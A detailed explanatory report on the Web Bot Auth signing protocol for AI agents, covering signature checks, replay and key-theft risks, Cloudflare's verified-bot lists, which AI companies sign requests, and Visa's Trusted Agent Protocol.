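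The verifier repeats the hash and also gets 2. It then confirms that 13B equals 3B + 2 × 5B, where 5B is the public key. If somebody had changed the domain, the hash would have been different, say 4, and the verifier would have compared 13B with 3B + 4 × 5B, or 23B, and rejected the request. The real scheme also divides by a fixed large number and keeps the remainder, but the check works for the same reason.

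The agent then adds three headers to its request:

```
Signature-Input: sig2=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="agent2");created=1735689600; ...
Signature: sig2=:RdNFx5Bj6au3YgAMQL/RzmUlZE8QZLIaXGRpw985hWnwPfMxT228NMk6ehRS1PSl4e8PhbNZACSanGdhEwYCCg==:
Signature-Agent: agent2="https://signature-agent.test"
```

The Signature-Input header repeats the list of components and the settings, under the label `sig2`. The Signature header holds the 64-byte signature, written as 88 characters. Half of those bytes encode a point and the other half a number. Signature-Agent gives the address of the agent's public keys. The agent doesn't send the signature base, because the verifier can rebuild it from the request and the list in Signature-Input.

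The labels `sig2` and `agent2` should match. Since a revision in August 2026, Meunier and Major have required each signature to cover the Signature-Agent entry with the same label. They seem not to have updated the test vector, so a strict verifier would reject the draft's own example.

### Fetching the key and checking the signature

When the verifier gets the request, it can check it as follows:

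1. It reads the three headers and checks that the tag is `web-bot-auth`.
2. It looks for a stored key with the right thumbprint that it got from signature-agent.test.
3. If it has none, it fetches the key directory from signature-agent.test.
4. It checks that the current time is before `expires`.
5. It rebuilds the signature base and checks the signature with the public key.

The directory is always at the same path on an operator's domain, /.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory. For the test vector it contains one key:

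```
{"keys":[{"kty":"OKP","crv":"Ed25519",
  "kid":"poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U",
  "x":"JrQLj5P_89iXES9-vFgrIy29clF9CC_oPPsw3c5D0bs","use":"sig"}]}
```

The public key is `x`. `kty` and `crv` give its type and curve, `use` shows that the key is for signatures, and `kid` is the thumbprint, which matches the `keyid` in the request. To compute a thumbprint, software writes out `crv`, `kty` and `x` in a fixed format, hashes the text with SHA-256 and encodes the result as 43 characters.

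An operator can't choose a key's thumbprint as it could choose a name, and a verifier can recompute the thumbprint to catch a wrong label. The draft itself contains a wrong label, because a key can have only one thumbprint and the sample directory lists the same public key under a different one, which starts "NFcWBst6".

The verifier normally caches the directory, so only an operator's first request has to wait for the fetch. Cloudflare requires operators to register first, because its service checks that the thumbprint belongs to a key it already knows rather than relying on finding directories this way.

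An operator can also put the exact address of a key file elsewhere on a domain in Signature-Agent, but this is weaker evidence of who owns the key. TLS, the encryption that protects web connections, confirms which domain sent the file, but many hosting services let customers publish files under the service's own domain. Internet standards reserve the standard path for the domain's operator, so a site that wants to match an agent to a name in robots.txt needs the agent's operator to publish a directory at that path.

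### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding the private key that matches the public key the verifier fetched signed the covered parts of the request. In the test vector, those parts are the domain example.com and the address of the keys, so the signature would also be valid on a request for a different page on that domain.

Meunier and Major list three things that it doesn't prove.

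Web Bot Auth doesn't prove who operates the agent. If someone registers a domain that looks like OpenAI's and publishes a key there, their requests will pass every check.

A valid signature also doesn't prove that the agent is benign. A scraper that copies a shop's whole catalogue every hour can sign each request correctly. So can an agent run by a respectable operator for a user with bad intentions, because the agent signs whatever requests the user's task leads it to make.

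The signature also doesn't prove that anyone authorised the request. If an agent orders a sofa, the signature gives the shop no evidence that the customer wanted one. Payment extensions are meant to supply some of that evidence, but the basic protocol doesn't cover users at all.

Web Bot Auth lets a site tell that today's visitor is the same party as yesterday's. The operator's name is its address rather than its key, so the name stays the same when the operator changes keys. This recognition is more useful for admitting agents than for excluding them, because a blocked operator can register a new domain the same day. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this. They designed the protocol for honest clients that want websites to recognise them.

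### Replaying a copied signature

Suppose an agent loads a product page from a shop and signs only the domain and the address of its keys, as in the test vector. Until the signature expires, anyone who obtains the three headers can attach them to any other request to the same shop, including a POST that places an order. Meunier and Major acknowledge this and recommend signing more of the request. If the signature also covered the method and path, the thief could only request the same product page again.

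The thief first has to see the headers, which TLS hides from someone listening on a café's wifi but not from a company that relays the request or an employee who can read server logs. Meunier and Major also warn operators against asking users to paste long-lived signatures into other companies' tools, because that would give those companies a working credential.

The expiry time limits how long a thief can use a copied signature. Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours. Rijo reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check for reused nonces. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* quotes an August 2025 request from OpenAI's Operator agent whose signature covered the method, path and domain and was valid for an hour.

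A signature lifetime of a day seems too long for a request that normally arrives in under a second, but very short lifetimes cause failures too. If an agent's clock is two minutes slow and its signatures last one minute, they all expire before they reach the website.

Checking nonces would stop replay altogether, but it is hard for a company with data centres around the world. A thief can send one copy of a signed request to Paris and another to Tokyo at the same moment, and the two data centres have to agree on which came first before either answers. The draft lets verifiers decide whether to check nonces. A website that wants more protection can refuse a request and ask the agent to sign again with a nonce.

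Christopher Patton of Cloudflare told the IETF's HTTP group that he and Jonathan Hoyland were concerned that the signatures might not be secure enough for Web Bot Auth. They proposed adding a value to the signature base that is specific to one TLS connection, so that a copied signature would fail on any other connection. A website behind a company like Cloudflare couldn't check that value itself, because the agent's connection ends at Cloudflare. The September draft doesn't include their proposal.

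Meunier and Major reject reusing signatures, since a signature that an agent reuses all day is in effect a password. Operators may be tempted to reuse them because web connections compress repeated headers, so sending one signature a hundred times takes less data than a hundred different ones.

### Stolen keys

If somebody steals an operator's private key, the operator can replace the public key in its directory but has no way to notify verifiers of the change. Each verifier keeps accepting the stolen key until it next fetches the directory. The draft's sample directory has a caching period of 24 hours, so a thief could keep impersonating the operator for most of a day after the operator discovers the theft.

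Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only measure that works faster, which is true for a copied signature. Short lifetimes don't help much against someone who has stolen the key, because the thief can keep signing new requests with the current time. Telling verifiers to keep directories for an hour instead of a day would help more, but they would have to fetch them 24 times as often.

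Verifiers must also stop accepting a key once it has been removed from the operator's directory. If the directory fails to load, they must keep the keys they already have, since otherwise one crashed server would cut the operator off from every website at once. However, a thief who could also knock the directory offline might be able to use a stolen key for longer.

RFC 9421 publishes the test vector's private key so that programmers can practise with it. The draft forbids using the key in live systems and advises verifiers to reject it.

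### Looking up the address and the key together

A carelessly built verifier could let one operator impersonate another without stealing its key. For example, the owner of evil.example could publish a key there and send a properly signed request. The verifier would fetch the key and store it under the key's thumbprint. The owner could then sign a second request with the same key but put https://goodbot.example in the Signature-Agent header.

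If the verifier searches its store by thumbprint alone, it finds the key, verifies the signature, and records a visit from goodbot.example. The real owner of goodbot.example can't detect this or stop it, even by changing keys, because the verifier never fetches the real directory. Meunier and Major therefore require verifiers to look up the address and the key together. A verifier that does so finds no stored key for goodbot.example with that thumbprint, so it fetches the site's directory and finds that the key isn't there either.

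At a November 2025 working group meeting, Hoyland raised the related risk that anyone can publish someone else's public key at their own address. The draft now requires the signature to cover Signature-Agent, so an impostor gains little by doing this. The owner of evil.example can list goodbot's key, but goodbot's requests name goodbot.example, and changing that name would invalidate the signature.

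A copied key could still cause trouble when companies share lists of operators' keys, as they already do with internet addresses. A list might say that a key belongs to evil.example when evil.example has only copied it from goodbot. To prevent this, the draft has the directory's server sign its response with each key it lists and include its own domain in what it signs. Only someone who holds goodbot's private key can produce that signature for the copied key. Without such a signature, a verifier that gets a key from a list may use it to check requests but mustn't attribute those requests to the address listed with the key.

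### Directory addresses that lead inside a network

To fetch a directory, the verifier visits an address a stranger supplied. An attacker can put the address of a company's internal server in the Signature-Agent header. The attacker can't reach that server from outside, but the company's verifier may be able to, and will send it a request on the attacker's behalf. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery.

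Meunier and Major advise verifiers to refuse private addresses, including those a machine uses to refer to itself. They also advise limiting a directory's size, the number of keys it holds and how long the verifier waits for it, because an attacker could otherwise tie up the verifier with a huge or very slow file. A flood of requests naming the same directory could overwhelm the server that hosts it, so a verifier should fetch the directory once for all of them.

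Verifiers that accept only registered operators, as Cloudflare does, largely avoid these dangers. But they give up one of the protocol's aims, which was to let an agent identify itself to a website it had never visited.

### Servers that change the request on the way

Many websites sit behind a proxy, a server that receives their requests and passes them on, sometimes with changes. If a proxy replaces the public domain, such as www.example.com, with a server's internal name, the website will build a different signature base from the agent's, and the check will fail even though the agent signed the request correctly.

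A proxy can avoid this by leaving the signed parts alone, or by checking the signature itself and reporting the result to the website. In the second case, the website relies entirely on the proxy's report, so it must ensure that outsiders can't send it a fake one. A proxy shouldn't send the agent's headers on to the site's other proxies as if the agent were contacting them, because that would be a replay.

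Sometimes an intermediary has a good reason to add its own signature. The draft gives the example of Alice, whose agent uses a browser that another company runs in the cloud. The agent signs the request, and the browser then signs both the request and the agent's signature. The website can verify both signatures, which show that the browser forwarded a request Alice's agent had signed, but not whether the agent had given the browser permission to act for it.

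### Verified, invalid and unverified requests

Meunier and Major advise verifiers to distinguish three outcomes for a signed request:

| Outcome | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The signature, key and times all pass | The test vector, in software that accepts test keys |
| Invalid | A check fails | The signature expired an hour ago |
| Unverified | The verifier lacks the information to decide | The operator's directory is offline |

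Counting every unverified request as a forgery would be simpler, though it would penalize honest operators whenever their servers failed. When a directory goes down, all requests that name it can become unverified at once for any verifier whose stored copy has just expired.

Some forged requests count as unverified rather than invalid. If an impostor names chatgpt.com but signs with a new key, the request is unverified because OpenAI's directory doesn't contain that key. If the impostor also copies the thumbprint of OpenAI's real key, the request is invalid because the signature doesn't match that key. A site should therefore neither trust an unverified request nor treat it as proof of fraud. The draft recommends that the site use its existing checks, such as address lists and reverse DNS, to decide.

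Most requests carry no signature. Meunier and Major insist that a verifier can't infer from a missing signature whether the sender is a person, a bot or somebody trying to hide. People's browsers don't sign requests, and neither do many harmless programs. Comet's requests to Amazon would have looked the same in this respect whether the customer or the Assistant was shopping.

There is one exception. If an operator announced that it signed every request, an unsigned request in its name would be suspicious. That evidence would come from the operator's promise rather than the protocol, and it would apply only to requests that used the operator's name.

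### From Cloudflare's proposal to a working-group draft

Meunier (2025) had proposed the signatures in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* by 7 May 2025. On 15 May, Cloudflare announced the idea on its blog, and Meunier wrote to the IETF's HTTP group about two drafts, one on signing and one on key directories, which he later merged.

In its post, Cloudflare also considered mutual TLS, in which the agent presents a certificate while setting up the encrypted connection. But a website has to ask for the certificate, and ordinary visitors who don't have one get an error message they can't dismiss. Cloudflare proposed letting bots signal that they have certificates, so that websites would ask only them. It prioritized signatures because RFC 9421 already existed and websites find it easier to add a check on headers than to change their encryption software.

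The IETF set up the Web Bot Auth working group on 23 October 2025. Its charter called for two technical specifications to go to the IETF's steering group by April 2026, one on authentication and one on conveying further information about bots. Operational guidance was to follow in August.

The group met in Montréal twelve days later. According to the minutes (IETF, 2025), several engineers wanted to know what problem the group was solving before they discussed solutions, and the chairs dropped the planned presentations of the details. Brian Campbell argued that mutual TLS would require fewer resources. Meunier conceded that the proposal had jumped to a solution.

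The more serious objections were about what websites would do with the signatures. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot run by Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, to check the prices shown to anonymous shoppers. If websites demanded signatures, the bot would have to identify itself, and a shop could show it different prices or turn it away. Gillmor feared that the overall effect would be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Alissa Cooper doubted that identity was a good guide to behaviour.

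Mark Nottingham, who had presented the original case for the work, saw a related danger: established bots would build up reputations over the years, and newcomers would struggle to compete. The draft's rule about unsigned requests responds to some of these worries, but it isn't binding, so a website can still block every unsigned request. David Schinazi, one of the chairs, said they had perhaps "jumped the gun", and that many people in the room disagreed with the charter.

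The group missed both April deadlines. In July 2026 it was still comparing approaches, and its agenda allotted 40 minutes each to Meunier's draft and Anonymous Bot Authentication, a rival proposal that would let bots in without naming them (IETF, 2026). The group adopted Meunier's draft on 1 September, according to the revision history in the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Adoption means only that the group has agreed to work on the text, which its members can still change. In early September, the group's page, the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, still listed the April and August deadlines.

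OpenAI was already signing Operator's requests when Cloudflare announced the proposal in May 2025, more than 15 months before the group adopted a draft. Meunier and Major have since changed the format of the Signature-Agent header, but they let verifiers accept the old format because some agents still send it.

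## OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta: who signs requests and who checks them

A signature helps an agent only if somebody checks it. Website owners can check signatures themselves, but Rijo says a company that relays their traffic usually does it for them. That company can fetch an operator's keys once and use them for every site it serves. It also decides what to call the agent and, unless the site owner changes the settings, whether to let it in.

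### Cloudflare's verified bots and signed agents

Cloudflare has published its list of verified bots since 2022. The list suited clients such as GPTBot, which do one repetitive job for the company that runs them. On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare began accepting Web Bot Auth signatures as proof of identity for this list.

Cloudflare's first list was less suited to agents that take instructions from thousands of users. Lee's *The age of agents* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book the best deal on a return flight to New York. The user, not the agent's operator, decides what the agent does. Cloudflare therefore added a second list, called signed agents, on 28 August 2025. An agent qualified if end users directed it, the platform it ran on signed its requests, and it followed Cloudflare's policy. The first outside members were ChatGPT agent, an open-source agent called Goose, and two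 companies that rent out cloud browsers, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

Cloudflare put two of its own products on different lists. Browser Rendering is a cloud browser that customers use for their own purposes, so Cloudflare classed it as a signed agent. URL Scanner uses Browser Rendering to scan web addresses, but Cloudflare classed it as a verified bot because Cloudflare alone directs its traffic and gives it a separate signature.

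Cloudflare merged the lists on 1 July 2026. According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, every member is now Verified and has a label that shows who can operate it. "Direct" means that only the operator can send requests under the bot's name, and "Intermediary" means that many users can. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, a public entry in the directory, names OpenAI as the operator, labels the agent an Intermediary and links to its keys. The label is useful to site owners who trust OpenAI but not everyone with a ChatGPT account.

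### Getting onto the list and staying there

To become a Verified bot, an applicant must identify itself honestly and behave well. It can prove its identity with a signature, with reverse DNS, or with a published address list and a stable user-agent string, so a Verified bot might not sign its requests. Good behaviour means obeying robots.txt, keeping to a reasonable rate of requests, and having no record of attacking sites or evading their owners' wishes.

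Until August 2026, a Cloudflare employee reviewed each application by hand, and applicants had to email the support team to learn its status. Laxman's *BotBase for Operators* reports that annual submissions of new bots had grown about sevenfold since 2023. Software now does the first review. It checks whether the bot is already in the directory and whether its user-agent pattern overlaps with another bot's. It then tests the proof of identity by fetching the address list, looking up the reverse DNS or validating a signature. A bot that passes can enter the directory at once, and Cloudflare's staff review the doubtful cases.

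The new form also has questions about what the bot does, how it uses the content it reads, and who runs it. These answers are harder to check in advance. A crawler whose operator has just applied may have no record of obeying or ignoring robots.txt, and the operator has good reason to promise that it will obey.

In October, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced a system that keeps checking whether Verified bots respect robots.txt and status code 429, which a server returns when a client sends too many requests.

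A bot can also lose its place for reasons that have little to do with crawling:

- Its address list includes addresses that other services use too.
- An attacker takes over its addresses.
- Its operator leaves security holes unpatched.
- Its traffic doesn't match its stated purpose.

Cloudflare will also delist an AI crawler that ignores a Crawl-delay line in robots.txt, a stricter rule than the internet standard. Perplexity lost its listing in 2025 for the behaviour described earlier. Cloudflare's documentation still gives Perplexity-User as an example of a verified AI assistant, though the entry may just be out of date.

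Cloudflare blocks unlisted bots by default, so a place on its list of Verified bots is valuable. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, describe losing it as "a deterrent with teeth". But being listed no longer guarantees entry, even for the best-known bots. Lee and Becker announced that from 15 September 2026 a site that blocked training crawlers would also block Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot, because these collect pages for both search and training. In August, Cloudflare set four disclosure requirements that such a crawler could meet to avoid the block (PPC Land, 2026).

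### A list of keys that anyone can publish

A website that doesn't use Cloudflare has to decide for itself whose signatures to accept. The Signature-Agent header gives the location of an agent's keys, but a small shop has no easy way to tell which of many unfamiliar domains belong to reputable operators.

Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposed a shared format for such knowledge on 30 October 2025. A registry, as Cloudflare calls it, is a plain text file with one web address on each line. A shop could write this one:

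```
# Agents that may use our checkout
https://chatgpt.com/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory
https://agent.bot.goog/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory
```

Anyone can write a registry and publish it on any file server, or email it. A library could maintain a list of academic crawlers, for example, and other libraries could import it. Website owners already share lists of IP addresses and robots.txt rules in this way. Cloudflare publishes its own list of trusted bots in the new format and has released sample code that lets a web server use several registries together.

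A site learns very little about a bot from the address of its key, so Cloudflare also proposed a "signature agent card", a file in which the operator describes the bot. The latest version is in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026). Its sample card describes a search bot that looks for cat pictures, averages ten requests a second and never exceeds a hundred. A card can also give a contact address so that a site owner can report a malfunctioning bot.

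Nobody checks these descriptions. Guerreiro and colleagues forbid verifiers to treat them as evidence of what a bot does, since a scraper's owner can write "obeys robots.txt" on a card whether or not it's true. If a card doesn't mention robots.txt, readers are to assume the bot makes no promise to obey it.

The format is less settled than Web Bot Auth. In late October 2026 it was still an individual proposal that the IETF working group hadn't adopted, and its appendix of test vectors contained only the word "TODO". The proposal would also let a Signature-Agent header point to a card instead of a key directory, but under the working group's current draft, verifiers are supposed to ignore a header entry written that way.

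### Charging crawlers for pages

On the day it began accepting signatures for verified bots, Cloudflare also opened a private trial of "pay per crawl", which let a participating site answer a crawler with status code 402, "Payment Required", instead of the page. Rijo points out that the two launches were connected, because a site that wants to charge a crawler has to know which crawler is making the request. A user-agent string wouldn't be enough, because an impostor could name OpenAI in the string, read a newspaper's whole archive, and leave OpenAI with the bill.

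A year later Cloudflare began moving from charges per crawl towards paying publishers when their work contributes to an AI system's answer. PPC Land reports that Cloudflare justified the change with data showing that more than half of the crawling by bots it considers legitimate fetches pages that haven't changed. Under per-crawl charges, publishers would earn the most from the most wasteful crawlers. A signature is less useful for the new kind of payment, because it shows who fetched an article but not whether the article helped to answer a question.

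Cloudflare still supports charging for access, and in September 2026 it offered site owners new tools for this (*The Internet has a second audience*). Galilee, Papper and Galloni suggest in Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* that a recipe site which never made money from ads could charge agents a fraction of a cent per fetch.

### Other companies that check signatures

Akamai, which also relays and filters traffic for websites, fetches the operator's key directory and validates the signature on its own servers. Its customers then choose whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the request. HUMAN Security and DataDome, which sell bot detection, validate signatures too, and DataDome does so for agents on Amazon's platform as well as OpenAI's. The hosting company Vercel and the shop platform Shopify also support the signatures. Cloudflare cites an example of a Signature-Agent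 header from Shopify that points to shopify.com, so Shopify apparently signs requests too.

These companies can all check the same signature, but they don't agree on what to call the agent that sent it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a help page for website owners, tells them how to admit the browser that ChatGPT uses on OpenAI's servers:

| Filtering or hosting company | Its name for OpenAI's browser | What the site owner has to do |
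|---|---|---|
| Akamai | ChatGPT Agent | Create a custom category for the agent and allow it |
| Cloudflare | "dots, OpenAI" in one menu, ChatGPT Operator in another | Allow it in the settings or write a firewall rule |
| HUMAN Security | ChatGPT Agent | Find it among the known bots and allow it |
| Vercel | chatgpt-operator | Nothing |

A website can also check signatures itself. SeatGeek, which sells event tickets, wrote its own check for ChatGPT's signatures in Kong, the software that receives its web traffic. Its engineers list several mistakes that make a genuine signature fail, such as including the query string in the path, or putting quotation marks around the Signature-Agent value when the header already has them. They tested their code by running real ChatGPT requests through Cloudflare's open-source library and comparing its signature base with their own. A company with engineers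 can evidently manage this, but a business without them, such as a typical restaurant, would probably struggle.

### OpenAI's ChatGPT agent

OpenAI has been signing requests the longest. It was signing those from Operator, its first browsing agent, by May 2025. It launched ChatGPT agent that July and began signing every request from the agent on 25 July, according to DataDome's *Detecting & Authenticating ChatGPT Agent* (2025).

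OpenAI's new ChatGPT agent needed signatures. Websites could identify OpenAI's other clients by their addresses, but DataDome found that ChatGPT agent had neither recognisable addresses nor usable reverse DNS. When Willison had the agent visit a page that displayed its request headers, in early August 2025, the user-agent string was Chrome's, but the Signature-Agent header gave "https://chatgpt.com" as the origin. OpenAI had therefore sent a browser's user-agent string, as Amazon accuses Perplexity of doing, but had also given websites a reliable way to find out whose agent it was.

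In late November 2026, OpenAI was signing requests from the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, a product that most filtering companies still list under its predecessors' names. OpenAI describes a Signature-Agent header in the older format, which verifiers may still accept.

### Google-Agent

Google published instructions for checking its signatures on 4 May 2026, about six weeks after it introduced the name Google-Agent. It signs only some of the agent's requests and doesn't say how many. Signed requests carry the identity https://agent.bot.goog.

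Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises websites to keep using IP addresses, reverse DNS and user-agent strings. Google explains that the draft may still change and that websites have spent decades building systems around IP addresses. Site owners have a more immediate reason to follow the advice, because a site that required signatures would turn away genuine Google-Agent visits that Google hadn't signed.

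To avoid delays, Google also suggests that a website could send the page first, check the signature afterwards, and penalise the sender's later requests if the check fails. This seems reasonable for a news article, since the site loses little by showing it to one impostor, but it would be a poor way to sell concert tickets.

### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon's cloud business lets other companies build and run agents on a platform called Bedrock AgentCore. By October 2025, the platform's cloud browser was signing its requests with a single key for the whole service. The signature shows a website that a visitor comes from AgentCore, but not which of Amazon's customers sent it. If one customer's agent misbehaves, a site that relies on the signature can't block it without blocking all the others.

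In September 2026, Rijo said Amazon still planned to give each customer a separate key. Cloudflare developed the registry format partly so that it could learn those keys in bulk. The keys would distinguish one company's agents from another's, but wouldn't identify the people using those agents.

Amazon's cloud business wants websites to admit its customers' agents, while its retail business has gone to court over an agent that Amazon says doesn't identify itself.

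### Meta's Muse and Meta-WebIndexer

Meta never announced that it was signing requests. On 30 October 2026, Jérôme Segura, a threat researcher at DataDome, reported signatures on requests from Meta's assistant, Muse, and one of its crawlers, Meta-WebIndexer. He dated the first signatures to about 12 October (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*). Some of the earliest signed requests seem to have carried the user-agent string Meta-ExternalTest, which Meta's documentation didn't include.

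Segura reported that Meta was signing more requests over time but that the number was still relatively small. He gave no count, though the share is probably tiny. DataDome's network handled 17.7 billion requests from AI agents in the second quarter of 2026, and DataDome found that traffic from Meta-WebIndexer had grown by 163% from the first quarter. At the end of October, Meta's documentation didn't mention signatures. Meta tells site owners to recognise its crawlers by user-agent string or IP address, and notes that the IP address is more secure.

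The signatures appeared about three weeks after Amazon began to block Muse for not identifying itself. Meta hasn't said why it started signing requests. The block may not be the reason, because a company of Meta's size may need more than three weeks to prepare such a test.

### Anthropic, Microsoft, Perplexity and xAI

Rijo doesn't mention any of these four in his September 2026 account of who signs. That is only weak evidence that they don't sign, since Meta's signatures went unreported for more than two weeks. Anthropic and Perplexity publish the IP addresses their crawlers use. Microsoft has joined Cloudflare, Google, Mozilla and Shopify in announcing tokens that would let a site vouch for a visitor without naming the visitor.

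| Developer | Client | What it signs | First known signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent, now ChatGPT Work's cloud browser | Every request | July 2025 (Operator by May 2025) |
| Amazon | Bedrock AgentCore's browser | Requests from all customers, with one key | By October 2025 |
| Google | Google-Agent | Some requests | By May 2026 |
| Meta | Muse and Meta-WebIndexer | A relatively small number of requests | About 12 October 2026 |
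| Anthropic, Microsoft, Perplexity, xAI | Any | No reports of signing | None |

Most of the busiest AI clients are missing from this table. According to DataDome, Meta-ExternalAgent made nearly 25% of the requests from the top AI agents on its network in February 2026, ChatGPT-User made 19.1% and Meta-WebIndexer made 14.3%. Of these three, only Meta-WebIndexer is known to sign any of its requests.

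### What an operator gains and loses by signing

The main benefit of signing is that websites block fewer of the agent's requests. Browserbase reasonably compares a signature to a passport and admits that its value depends on how many sites accept it. Browserbase also wants its identity to show that a trustworthy human is behind the agent, but a signature can't show that, because the company may have misjudged some of its customers.

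Signing also protects operators from impersonation. DataDome counted 16.4 million requests that falsely claimed to come from Meta-ExternalAgent and 7.9 million that falsely claimed to come from ChatGPT-User. Even so, fakes were a small share of the requests made under each client's name. The share was highest for PerplexityBot, at less than 2.4%. None of these three clients is known to sign its requests, perhaps because address lists already expose most of the fakes.

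But signing also makes an agent very easy to block. Cloudflare always gives requests from its own signed Browser Rendering service a bot score of 1, meaning Cloudflare is certain they are automated. In autumn 2026 Cloudflare added settings that let site owners allow or refuse the most popular personal agents individually, so a site owner can now block OpenAI's agent and still allow the others.

Whether an operator benefits from signing therefore depends largely on where its agent runs. A cloud browser's requests come from a data centre, so a website is likely to suspect it whether or not it signs, and a signature can improve its chances with sites that welcome agents. All the signing agents in the table run in the cloud. An agent in a customer's own browser, such as Comet's Assistant, can often pass for the customer, and its operator would give up that advantage by signing. Cloudflare's policy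 of blocking unlisted bots gives such an operator little reason to sign, because it applies only to traffic that Cloudflare recognises as automated.

HUMAN Security's *ChatGPT Agent* warns website owners that an assistant that can't read their site will recommend a competitor's. HUMAN sells software for managing agents, so it benefits if owners heed the warning, but a hotel that agents can't book probably will lose some guests.

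### Who decides which agents get in

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* argues that although the protocol may be open, the programme that makes a signature worth having is not. An operator must apply to Cloudflare and meet its policy, and Cloudflare may remove a bot from the list when it sends little or no traffic. Agent Community thinks it is fair to call this both quality control for Cloudflare's customers and gatekeeping for everyone else.

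An older version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required a bot to make more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains, so that it would show up in Cloudflare's sampled data. This condition would have been especially hard for a new agent to meet if websites blocked it for being unlisted. The requirements that Cloudflare published in July 2026 don't mention a traffic minimum.

The charter of the IETF's working group also warns about choke points, places where one company can hold up everybody's traffic. Galilee and colleagues share the worry, at least in principle, and describe a future in which a handful of companies control identity and payments and everyone else has to go through them. They respond that Web Bot Auth is an open standard anyone can implement, that Cloudflare is "one option, not the whole stack", and that Cloudflare's own products get no privileged access.

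SeatGeek's experience supports the first part of this reply, since SeatGeek checks OpenAI's signatures without asking Cloudflare's permission. The registry format would let other organisations compete with Cloudflare in judging which bots deserve trust. Cloudflare's influence is also limited outside its network, where, as PPC Land notes, the declarations operators make to Cloudflare are only assertions.

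Even with open standards, Cloudflare has power because it sets the defaults. If a site owner never opens the settings page, Cloudflare's list determines which agents can use the site, and an operator that Cloudflare rejects can't make up for this by persuading a few independent websites to admit its agents. Cloudflare also judges its own products for the list and does business with some of the operators on it. In July 2026, for example, it began a trial that gives OpenAI access to signals from its network. None of this shows that Cloudflare has treated anyone unfairly, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it had.

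Lee and Becker also concede that their system may work only for those who can accept being identifiable, and small sources of traffic need privacy. A volunteer who runs an agent from home might have to either attach a permanent public name to its visits or let many sites turn it away.

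## Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Cloudflare's hashed user ID: identifying the customer behind an agent

Suppose a ticket shop notices somebody using ChatGPT's cloud browser to buy up seats for resale. If OpenAI's signature is the only identification the shop receives, it must either block everyone who uses that browser or keep selling to the reseller.

Cloudflare calls this problem "transitive trust", because a site may trust an agent's operator but not every person who instructs the agent. Cloudflare's settings for individual personal agents don't help, since each setting applies to all of an agent's users.

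Websites had a similar problem with VPNs, which send many people's traffic through shared servers. A site could block a VPN and ask visitors to switch it off. In *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, Rijo (2026) reports that Bryan Becker of Cloudflare argues this approach won't work for agents once they make up most of the traffic. Becker doesn't say when that will happen, and it could be some way off.

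Visa and Cloudflare have each tried to give websites more than the name of an agent's operator. In Visa's protocol, the agent sends the shop information about the customer it is acting for. Cloudflare's identifier is derived from the customer's login username.

### What Visa added to Web Bot Auth

Visa developed the Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare, and Cloudflare (2025) announced it on 14 October 2025. It lets an online shop recognise AI agents that Visa has approved. The agent signs its requests much as it would under Web Bot Auth, with a few changes:

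| | Web Bot Auth draft | Visa's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the public key | The operator's own domain | Visa's registry of approved agents |
| Tag | `web-bot-auth` | `agent-browser-auth` when browsing, `agent-payer-auth` when paying |
| Exact page | The agent may sign it | The agent signs it |
| Nonce | Optional | The verifier checks that nobody has used it recently |
| Customer and card | Not covered | The agent can send details of both |

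The registry matters most to small shops because Visa has already vetted every agent in it, so the shops don't have to judge unfamiliar domains themselves. But an agent Visa hasn't approved will fail the check even if it signs its requests correctly, which gives Visa some of the power over shopping agents that Cloudflare has over bots in general.

The tags keep browsing separate from paying. Because the agent signs the tag, a thief who copies a browsing request can't relabel it as a payment without invalidating the signature. But verifiers that follow the Web Bot Auth draft look for a different tag, `web-bot-auth`, so an agent may need to attach a second signature for ordinary websites to recognise it too.

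Nonces are easier to check when signatures expire quickly, because a verifier needs to store each nonce only until its signature expires. A verifier with several data centres still has to share the stored nonces between them.

### One purchase, from product page to checkout

Ana asks her agent to buy a kettle from kettles.example. The agent requests the product page at 10:00 with a signature that, let us say, expires at 10:05. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* explains how a verifier checks such a request:

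1. It confirms that the current time is between 10:00 and 10:05.
2. It looks for the nonce in its store of recent ones and rejects the request if it finds it there.
3. It checks that the tag is `agent-browser-auth`, since Ana's agent is only browsing.
4. It rebuilds the signature base and checks the signature, as under Web Bot Auth.

The shop now knows that an agent approved by Visa has asked to see this kettle. According to VentureBeat, the agent also sends data showing whether it intends to retrieve product details or buy something, and whether its customer already has an account with the shop. If Ana has one, the shop can treat her as a returning customer even though the request comes from a machine in a data centre.

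When Ana's agent reaches the checkout, it signs a new request with a new nonce and the tag `agent-payer-auth`. It can optionally send payment data too. The protocol doesn't move money, as the payments company Eco points out, so the shop charges Ana's card through its usual system.

Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that separate signatures cover the customer's details and the payment. If the agent identifies the reseller's account or card, these signatures should let the ticket shop refuse that customer and keep selling to other people who use the same agent. But if the reseller has no account with the shop, the shop may learn very little about them before checkout.

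Visa also expects fewer chargebacks, in which a customer disputes a payment and the bank takes the money back from the shop. That seems reasonable where a fraudster's bot poses as a well-known agent. The signatures would help less if a thief got into Ana's account with the operator and ordered ten kettles, because her agent would sign those requests too. They also can't show whether the agent bought the kettle Ana asked for.

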